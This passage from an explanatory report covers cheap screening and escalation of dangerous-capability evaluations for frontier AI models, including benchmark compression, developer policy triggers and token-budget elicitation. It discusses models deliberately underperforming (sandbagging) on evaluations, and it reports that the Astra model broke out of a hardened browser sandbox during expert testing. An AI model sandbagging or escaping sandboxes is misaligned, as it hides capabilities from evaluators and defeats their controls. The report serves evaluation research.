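They divided the value of each item by the average number of tokens earlier models had used on it. Reaching an error of 7 points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000, a reduction of 85%. Random selection needed almost 400,000. The reduction was possible because token use varied so much between items. With GPT-4o, one task about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens per item as a set of questions on world religions.

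Choosing the cheapest items regardless of how informative they were gave much worse predictions. The cost-aware method often picked short general-knowledge questions from MMLU, which took about 120 tokens each, but it rarely used several other cheap benchmarks because their items were less informative.

The money saved on a single test is small. At $10 per million tokens, 141,000 tokens cost $1.41 and 22,000 cost 22 cents. The savings matter more to a developer that tests a model repeatedly during training. EleutherAI, a research group, released 2,464 saved versions of its Pythia models, as Hugging Face notes, and evaluating that many versions can cost more than training them.

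The study also found that, for a fixed number of items, predictions usually improved when the items came from more tasks. An evaluator who can run only 128 short questions should therefore spread them over many subjects instead of using them all on one or two.

The data give only limited evidence about current frontier models. The strongest models in the main data, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the frontier, and the tasks were mostly short, with clear right answers. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because they cost more to run and have extra settings to control. In a small check with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks, the predictions did not get significantly worse.

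### Predicting whole benchmarks

Item response theory needs a record of which items each earlier model got right, but developers often publish only total scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a method that uses only the totals. It first stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where models bunch together. It then predicts each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general difficulty, and a two-factor correction that allows for a model being better at some kinds of work than others.

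The researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. Differences in test conditions explain part of the error. The public scores came from many sources, and the software used to run a benchmark can by itself change the result by more than 5 points.

An evaluator would usually start with far fewer scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a set of five benchmarks that predicted scores across the table with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of tests in science, general knowledge, programming and mathematics had a median error of 4.55 points. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same data they used to measure the error.

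They also ran a more realistic test on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when the method was given one score from the new model, 4.83 with five scores and 2.57 with ten. However, these medians include the scores the method was given, counted as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and the method is given ten of them, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real ones. Part of the improvement from five scores to ten therefore comes from this way of counting.

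Predictions of which model is better were more dependable. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. This helps a company choose between models, but an evaluator checking for a dangerous capability needs to know whether one model has passed a fixed threshold, and an error of 5 or 10 points could change that answer.

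### Earlier methods and their requirements

Researchers began shrinking broad benchmarks soon after they became expensive to run. Running HELM on its original 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in charges and computing, according to Hugging Face. Perlitz and colleagues (2023) found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

The Flash-HELM procedure applies this finding. Evaluators first give every model a short version of the test, then test more thoroughly only the models near the top, where small differences affect the ranking. Suppose a full test has 1,000 items and there are 100 models. An evaluator could give all 100 models 20 items, give the best 20 another 200, and then run all 1,000 on the best 5. That takes 11,000 trials instead of 100,000. The models at the bottom get imprecise scores, which is acceptable because evaluators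 don't need to know whether a model came 80th or 85th.

The same idea works for one model and many capabilities, except that the evaluator should spend more on testing capabilities that are close to a dangerous threshold, even if the model scores lower on them than on others.

tinyBenchmarks (2024) instead reduces the number of items within a benchmark. It groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, then picks a representative item from each group. A new model answers only these items, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. Item response theory helps estimate the model's results on the items left out. Hugging Face reports that the method cut MMLU from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. For a model that gets half the items right, a random sample of 100 would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

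By 2026 there were many such methods. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and sorted the methods by the information they use. The main choices are:

| Method | What evaluators need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose items at random or by their content | Only the items | Small samples give noisy scores |
| Choose items using earlier models' answers | Many full results from earlier models | The patterns may not hold for a new model |
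| Choose items after a short trial of the new model | A cheap signal from that model | A weak signal can miss important items |
| Predict some benchmarks from others | Earlier results on the whole set | Links between benchmarks may not hold for a new model |
| Choose each item after the previous answer | Usually earlier results, and time to run items in sequence | Testing is slower, and each model takes a different test |

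Ling and colleagues conclude that no single compression ratio is safe for every benchmark. The number of items an evaluator needs depends on how small a difference matters, how many kinds of task the test must cover, and how often the evaluator can accept being wrong. A short test that preserves the overall ranking can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

They also point out that the cost of collecting earlier results should be counted. An evaluator with a new set of biology questions has no record of how past models answered them. Running 50 old models to save money on one new model would make sense only if the evaluator expects to reuse the questions many times.

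*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a simple method called BestRand, which combines random subsets of items with results from earlier models. It was the most accurate option when only a few earlier models were available, and comparable to the best alternatives when there were hundreds or thousands.

### Smaller savings on agentic tasks

The savings are smaller on the most expensive tests. Hugging Face reports reductions of 100 to 200 times on static benchmarks, where the model gives one answer to each question, but only 2 to 3.5 times on agentic ones. It found no general method for reducing tests in which an agent has to train another model.

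The agentic figure comes from Ndzomga, who kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. In item response theory, such tasks provide at least 84% of the maximum information about an agent of typical ability. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, which is a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction. On GAIA, it cut 165 tasks to 82 and saved a median of $70 per run.

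The savings are smaller for two main reasons. Agentic benchmarks often have only 50 to 300 tasks, so they contain fewer redundant ones to remove. Their results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, which makes patterns from earlier runs less reliable.

The shorter tests kept agents in nearly the right order but were much worse at predicting actual scores. In Ndzomga's tests, the best selection methods explained 65% of the variation in scores for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, compared with 90% under easier conditions. Ndzomga advises against using the shorter tests to make claims about absolute capability, which safety evaluators usually need to make.

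Tasks that nearly every agent fails do not help rank ordinary agents, so dropping them improves a leaderboard. Dropping them can weaken a cyber evaluation, though, because the hardest tasks may be the closest to a serious attack, and a new model's first success on one could matter more than its rank.

It may be possible to predict agentic scores without running agents. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on four agentic benchmarks from 100 short items that did not involve an agent. They had results for 14 models on the agentic benchmarks and on 19 cheap ones. For each agentic benchmark, they looked for cheap items on which models' results tracked their agentic scores. They then fitted an equation to 13 models, used it to predict the score of the 14th, and repeated this until each model had been left out once.

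| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing software, with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions had an average error of 3.8 points and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, one SWE-bench Verified task cost $1.19, while most of the cheap items cost less than two cents.

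Predictions can have a low average error and still be poor at telling models apart. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation, and the predictions accounted for only about 37% of the variation in the models' scores. When all the models have similar scores, even a method that predicted the same score for every model could have a small error.

Of the 100 items chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 tested the understanding of images, although the benchmark consists of written programming problems. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated current frontier models well, whereas most of the models had already mastered the ordinary coding items. The prediction therefore relies on models that program well also being good at understanding images. A developer that improved only its model's vision could raise the predicted programming score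 without changing the model's programming ability.

### Models much stronger than their predecessors

Most of these methods learn from earlier models' results (the exceptions choose items at random or by their content), so a large jump in ability can make them unreliable. For example, suppose that under item response theory a test has 100 items, all with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0. For a model with θ = 0, the test provides 25 units of information, and the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.2. A model with θ = 5 has a 99.3% chance of solving each item. For that model, the test provides only about 0.66 units and the standard error is more than 1.2, so the evaluator can tell that the model is very strong but not how strong.

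Adding harder items helps only if evaluators know how hard they are. If every earlier model failed an item, evaluators can tell that it is hard but not how hard. Krumdick and colleagues removed such items when they fitted their statistical model, then assumed that a new model would fail them too. This is a sensible guess for a typical model, but an entirely new capability would probably appear first on those items.

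The methods can still work when models improve at an ordinary pace. The 27 models in the BenchPress test were all newer than the data used to predict them, and five scores from each were enough for useful estimates. Ndzomga found that rankings of agents held up over three and a half months of new submissions, but warned that a sudden jump can quickly make the chosen tasks outdated. In that case, evaluators need to run the full benchmark again.

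Ling and colleagues similarly conclude that methods based on earlier models' answers may lose their advantage over random sampling when new models are much better. Random sampling is also useful to an evaluator who suspects a jump in capability, because its margin of error depends only on the new model's own answers.

### Skills that depart from the general factor

A screen based on a few general tests predicts the score that is typical for a model's overall strength, so it works badly for a model with one unusual skill. Suppose hacking scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the general factor and a standard deviation of 15 points across models. Even if an evaluator measured the general factor perfectly, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of 9 points. If the errors were normally distributed, about 1 model in 44 would score more than 18 points higher on hacking than predicted.

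A developer can produce such a gap by training a model heavily on one kind of task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research that links the domain factor in their data to how much a model trained on a benchmark's type of task. CyberGym, a test of work with software vulnerabilities, was among the five benchmarks closest to one end of that factor. Hacking skill therefore seems to depend on more than general ability, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

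A clearer example is Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised for mathematics, which was the hardest model for Krumdick and colleagues to predict. Allowing for several abilities instead of one greatly reduced the error. But a statistical method can estimate a separate ability only if that ability affected the results of earlier models. If no earlier model was unusually good at designing biological agents, the method cannot estimate that ability separately.

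Other models can be unusual in less obvious ways. *Anchor Points* (2023), which introduced the idea of representative items, found that correlations learned from one group of models did not carry over well to every new model, and that predictions for the outliers were considerably worse. This matters for safety evaluation because a model with an unexpected dangerous skill is by definition an outlier, so predictions for it may be poor even when average accuracy is good.

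These studies mostly measured ordinary skills, so they do not show how often dangerous capabilities differ from what the general factor predicts. Until someone measures that, it is safer to test each dangerous capability directly, even with only a few items, and compare the results with the prediction.

A small direct test can reveal when a model's score is far from the predicted one. Suppose that general tests predict a score of 20% on laboratory troubleshooting questions, but the model's true rate is 60%. An evaluator asks 16 questions and looks more closely if the model gets at least seven right. A model with a true rate of 20% would get at least seven right about 3% of the time, while this model would do so 94% of the time. Testing 90 capabilities this way takes 1,440 questions, which would cost about $13 at the price Song and colleagues list for a graduate-level science question.

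Smaller departures are harder to detect. If the true rate were 35% instead of 60%, the model would get seven or more right only about 31% of the time. Short questions also cannot replace long agentic tasks for testing skills such as carrying out a complete cyberattack. For those skills, an evaluator has to decide whether the result of a cheap test is worrying enough to justify paying for the long task.

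## When a cheap result should trigger a costly test

Evaluators should decide which results will lead to a deep test before they run the cheap one, because a close release date makes it tempting to explain away a worrying score. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described how large developers make this decision using three types of assessment, each more expensive and realistic than the last.

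A relative capability assessment compares a new model with models the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests the skills that most people lack and would need to cause the harm. A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of the harmful scenario, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

| Assessment | What goes in | Result that ends the process | Result that escalates it | Time |
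|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Automated benchmark scores for the new model and earlier ones | The model is weaker than one judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | A gain that could put the model near a threshold, or a new kind of ability | Days |
| Bottleneck | Specialist questions, expert probing and sometimes controlled trials, with human experts' results for comparison | The model lacks at least one skill that the scenario requires | The model gets past every bottleneck that specialists can identify | A few days to a couple of weeks |
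| Threat simulation | Trials in which people attempt the steps with and without the model, or in which the model attacks test systems alone | The model helps little in realistic conditions, or adds only a small risk | The model performs well, so the developer estimates the risk and tests its safeguards | Longer, depending on the study |

Developers sometimes depart from this order. They may run two types of test at once, or do an uplift study early to check whether the specialists chose the right bottleneck.

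### What each assessment can settle

Comparing a new model with earlier ones is cheap because the benchmarks run automatically. Developers can start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. Both models in a comparison need the same prompts and settings, and the questions should not have been in either one's training data. The benchmark has to be hard enough to show a difference between them.

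Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large total increase. Suppose a developer judges one model safe after thorough testing, then approves five successors because each scores only 3 points higher than the last. The fifth scores 15 points higher than the only model tested thoroughly. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the thoroughly tested one.

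A bottleneck assessment can stop once the model fails at one skill, because an attacker who needs five skills is stuck without any one of them. It usually begins with automated tests, then moves to manual tests, technical analysis and expert review. If the results are unclear, evaluators may improve their prompts and tools and test again, which takes more time. They often use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

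The difficult part is deciding what score shows that a bottleneck has gone. Developers often use human experts' performance as the reference point, but the Forum suggests that simulations can supply a better one. For instance, if novices completed a simulated procedure only with models that scored above 70% on a troubleshooting test, evaluators could use 70% as the level of concern for later models.

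A small threat simulation can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices complete a procedure without a model and 20% complete it with one. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Paying them $150 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $1.2 million. With 20 people in each group, the expected result would be two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

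Simulations may also finish too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company supported an extensive laboratory trial to help settle whether its models posed a high biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The Forum suggests running them periodically on representative models instead of before every release. A positive result would apply to later models of at least equal ability, but a negative one would soon go out of date.

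A simulation can also overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Warnings during training

A large developer may have too many training runs in progress to examine them all closely. Some developers exclude runs that use little computing power, unless the model has a specialised purpose, such as working with biological sequences. For the rest, they can use leading indicators, which are cheap measurements that provide early signs that a capability that is expensive to test for may have appeared.

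One such indicator is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Evaluators can track a half-trained model's perplexity on virology papers or computer code before the model can follow the instructions in an ordinary benchmark.

The useful signal is a result that breaks from the usual pattern. Suppose that perplexity on a set of virology papers, measured at the same stage of training, fell by about 10% with each of the last four generations of a model. If it fell by 25% with the next generation, evaluators would have good reason to test that model's biology skills straight away. They still would not know whether the model could help anyone build a weapon, because researchers cannot yet reliably translate gains on such measures into real-world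 abilities. The best indicator may also change from one training run to the next.

Evaluators can also get early warning by giving partial credit. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a model's chance of completing each one rises from 50% to 70%. Its chance of completing all ten rises from 0.1% to only 2.8%, so in 20 trials of the full attack the evaluators would probably see no successes. If they scored each step separately, they would see a gain of 20 percentage points.

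When an indicator jumps in a risky area, the Forum recommends investigating immediately. If further tests confirm the concern, the developer may strengthen security for the rest of the training run, restrict which staff can use the model, or add technical safeguards before any internal use.

A score far below the expected pattern can also call for more testing. The test may be faulty, for example because a browser tool is broken, or the model may be refusing questions. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly, its reported score is 56%, but it scored 80% on the questions it attempted. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

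Evaluators can start with inexpensive checks, such as counting refusals, reading a sample of transcripts and running a few easy items that the model should certainly pass. If they suspect sandbagging, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a method of testing that overcomes it or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. For example, if earlier results predicted a score of 70%, give or take 10 points, and the model scored 40% without any explanation that anyone could find, the evaluators could proceed as though it had scored 80%.

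### Leaving a safety margin

If evaluators start a deep test only once a model reaches a dangerous level, they have no time left to respond. They therefore need a warning level below the capability threshold. The gap between the two, called the safety margin, has to allow for errors in the test and for later improvement in the model.

Suppose specialists set the threshold at 80% on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The score has a standard error of 4 points, and better prompts and tools have typically added 10 points in the months after a release. Evaluators should then start a deep test when a model scores 62%, which is 80% minus two standard errors (8 points) and the expected 10-point gain. If the developer will keep training the model before the next test, the deep test should start at an even lower score.

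The last adjustment is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and the threshold. On its page of policy updates, the company acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it relied instead on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). It removed the number from the policy in October 2024 because the science could not support a precise one.

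Evaluators don't need a precise buffer if they test again sooner when a result is close. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model fell only just below a threshold, a senior official could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. The Forum similarly suggests treating an assessment as valid for a limited time, since outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release.

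### Triggers in current policies

Anthropic's version 2.2 had an unusually specific trigger. The company first made a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in risky domains, the model had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

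Effective compute measures an improvement by how much extra training computation would have produced it. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds methods that make each unit twice as effective, effective compute rises fourfold. Each new model was compared with the last one to receive comprehensive testing, so small improvements added up. Three successive 1.5-fold gains multiply to 3.4-fold, and only the fourth, which brings the total to 5.1-fold, triggers a new assessment.

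If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the official in charge could still order it. If it met either one, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. That assessment had to identify the most likely threats, give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

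The same policy used a cheaper test to decide when to run a harder one. The company could rule out the ability to automate AI research by showing that a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could complete them, the company would start testing for the full capability. Under the original policy, a similar result automatically led to stronger safeguards.

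Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February 2026, moved away from numerical triggers for testing. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

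Under its framework, OpenAI combines automated "scalable evaluations" with "deep dives" by experts, which it uses to check that the automated tests still work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needs tests that can keep up. AI Lab Watch's commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the deep dives as more rigorous but less frequent.

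OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

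The thresholds help determine which tests a model gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for High and Critical capabilities in biology, Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and High capabilities in self-improvement.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the trigger is again a judgement, because a company tests only for the risks it considers systemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company meets the Code.

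### How OpenAI escalated its tests of Astra

OpenAI acted on a cheap result about its Astra model before it had finished the expensive tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that, after experts' assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged further testing with government agencies and outside organisations.

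These steps were expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, so the early test results were only part of the reason.

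The further tests used harder and less familiar targets. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an evaluation from recently disclosed software flaws because public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. While working on this evaluation, Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws). In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

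An outside assessment shows how much depends on the choice of cheap test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short challenges that each tested one skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Two of the three scores reached the maximum, so they could not show the limit of Astra's skill, and the third barely changed. An evaluator who used only these challenges might have seen only a modest improvement. But Astra also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

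Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts reported that it succeeded against a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams may have used "hardened" for different levels of protection, or given the model different tools and amounts of time. Deep tests can also produce conflicting results, so a developer should decide in advance what would count as crossing the threshold.

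### Fixed triggers or judgement

Outsiders can check whether a company has followed a fixed trigger. In its review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A company could hardly admit to a similar breach of a rule based on "significantly more capable" models, because that rule has no date or score for judging whether the company broke it.

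Loose triggers also give the most discretion to the people under the most pressure to release the model. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Otherwise, the board's independent trust can request one.

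Zvi raises a different objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which is that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific harms that someone has named and can measure. To be a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A dangerous ability without a good test would not be tracked, however clearly OpenAI defined its triggers. OpenAI has a second list for risks that need more research, including sandbagging and the ability to undermine safeguards, but it does not routinely measure these in the same way.

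Developers have practical reasons for wanting flexibility. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its staff to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and a fixed list of tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early. Effective compute was an experimental measure, and the company could not convert better prompting and tools into the same units, so it used six months of calendar time for those.

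Cheap tests can also stop being useful as triggers. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic had a similar problem with automated research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but acknowledged that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When nearly every new model passes the screening test, it makes sense to do the follow-up by default.

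These arguments support flexibility about which tests to run much better than flexibility about when to run them. A six-month deadline still works after a benchmark has become too easy. The problem with the three-month rule was that the interval was too short, and Anthropic fixed that by doubling it. A policy could set a latest date for the next full assessment, let evaluators choose the methods, and allow them to start early if a result surprises them. It would also be useful to require an assessment after a set gain in capability, but only while the tests can still measure that gain.

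### Where to set the cut-off

Even with a clear policy, evaluators have to choose the score at which a screening test flags a capability. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to flag too many capabilities rather than miss a dangerous one. Whether that works depends on how many flags they have the budget to follow up.

A screening test's sensitivity is how often it flags a capability that the model has, and its specificity is how often it clears one that the model lacks. Lowering the score needed to flag a capability raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

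In this invented example, an evaluator has a list of 40 capabilities, and the model has 4 of them at a concerning level. For each capability, a screening test costs $1,000 and a deep test, which is always right, costs $25,000. The budget is $220,000. The figures are averages over many such rounds, so some are not whole numbers.

Without screening, the budget pays for 8.8 deep tests. If the evaluator chooses them at random, one in ten will find a concerning capability, so the tests will find 0.88 of the 4 on average.

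Screening all 40 capabilities costs $40,000 and leaves enough for 7.2 deep tests. With a strict cut-off that gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the screen flags 3.6 of the 4 concerning capabilities and 3.6 of the 36 others. The evaluator can deep-test all 7.2 and find the 3.6 concerning ones, four times as many as before.

A more cautious evaluator might lower the cut-off to get 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The test then flags 3.96 concerning capabilities and 10.8 others, about 14.8 in total. But the budget still pays for only 7.2 deep tests, less than half the number flagged. If the evaluator picks flagged capabilities at random, the deep tests find about 1.9 concerning ones. Deep-testing every flagged capability would find 3.96 and cost about $409,000.

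| Plan | Capabilities flagged | Deep tests | Concerning capabilities found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | None | 8.8 | 0.88 | $220,000 |
| Strict cut-off | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | $220,000 |
| Loose cut-off, random follow-up | 14.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | $220,000 |
| Loose cut-off, highest scores first | 14.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 | $220,000 |
| Loose cut-off, full follow-up | 14.8 | 14.8 | 3.96 | $409,000 |

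A loose cut-off therefore needs either more money for follow-up or a way to rank the flagged capabilities. An evaluator can simply start with the highest scores. The 7.2 capabilities that pass the strict cut-off also pass the loose one, so testing them first still finds 3.6 concerning capabilities. The other 7.6 can wait, since they include only 0.36 concerning capabilities on average, or about a 5% chance for each.

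Testing every capability on the waiting list would cost another $189,000, or about $525,000 for each additional concerning capability found. That is worth paying if missing one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but hard to justify for a capability that could do only minor harm. An evaluator who cannot afford the tests can still give the developer the list, and the developer can add safeguards for the most serious capabilities without waiting for proof that the model has them.

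A cheaper second test can shorten the list, as a bottleneck assessment is meant to do in the Forum's sequence. If the evaluator gives the 14.8 flagged capabilities another test costing $1,000 each, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, 4.6 capabilities remain for deep testing, of which 3.56 are concerning. The whole process costs about $171,000. At $4,000 per test, the total is about $215,000, just within the budget. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two multiple-choice tests would probably miss the same practical skills, so the second test should use a different format.

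The number of flags also varies from round to round. With the strict cut-off, the test would flag more than seven capabilities in about 41% of rounds. If the evaluator had the budget for exactly seven deep tests and chose at random whenever there were more flags, the average number of concerning capabilities found would fall from 3.6 to about 3.3. Keeping a small reserve for extra tests, or ranking the flagged capabilities, would recover most of the difference.

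The share of flags that are real also depends on how common concerning capabilities are. In the example, half of the flags from the strict test are real. If the model had only one concerning capability instead of four, the same test would flag 0.9 real ones and 3.9 false ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be real. Evaluators who see many false alarms may conclude that the test is bad and raise the cut-off, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

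In practice, nobody knows how sensitive a screening test is for a new model. If its sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%, the strict plan would flag 5.6 capabilities and find 2 of the 4 concerning ones. The evaluator would follow up every flag and finish with $40,000 unspent, which could look like a good result. If the evaluator then spent $25,000 of that on testing one randomly chosen capability that the screen had cleared, the chance of finding a missed one would be only about 6%.

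## How a shallow first test misses a capability

A screening test's sensitivity depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. A shallow test limits all of these. A low score may then mean that the model lacks the capability, or only that the test stopped too soon, allowed too few attempts or supplied poor tools. The model may also have refused the task or deliberately underperformed.

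### Running out of tokens

Evaluators usually set a token budget, a limit on how much text a model may read and produce in one trial. The scaffold resends the whole history at every step, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step uses up a 2.5-million-token budget after about 70 steps. It therefore can't finish a task that takes a hundred steps, though the limit doesn't affect one that takes ten.

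Low token limits used to do little harm. Older models soon lost track of long tasks, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. But models released since November 2025 have made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

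McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's fullest study of the problem, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Their set-up differed from the usual one in three ways:

- **Larger budgets.** On the five main benchmarks, each trial could use 5 million to 30 million tokens.
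- **Context compaction.** When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. This let a trial continue after it would otherwise have overflowed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.
- **Repeated submissions.** A model could submit up to 999 answers in one trial. In half the trials it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

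Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback and five without. The table shows how much the larger budgets raised the average score. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because some budgets rose much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
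| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its usual budget was already close to the one tested. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. A screening test with a smaller budget would understate performance by much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post on the same work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

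The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems, so each one accounts for more than 8 points of a model's score in a single pass. Gains also varied widely between models.

Scores on HealthBench hardly improved with the larger token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Agents can do this in much of cybersecurity. One of the two cyber benchmarks has 71 tasks in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens.

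The second cyber benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest model had stopped improving at a low level, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had stopped at a high one.

### What repeated submissions added

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best one was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 each on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, models made 90% of this gain within three submissions, so a screening test that allows three can capture most of it.

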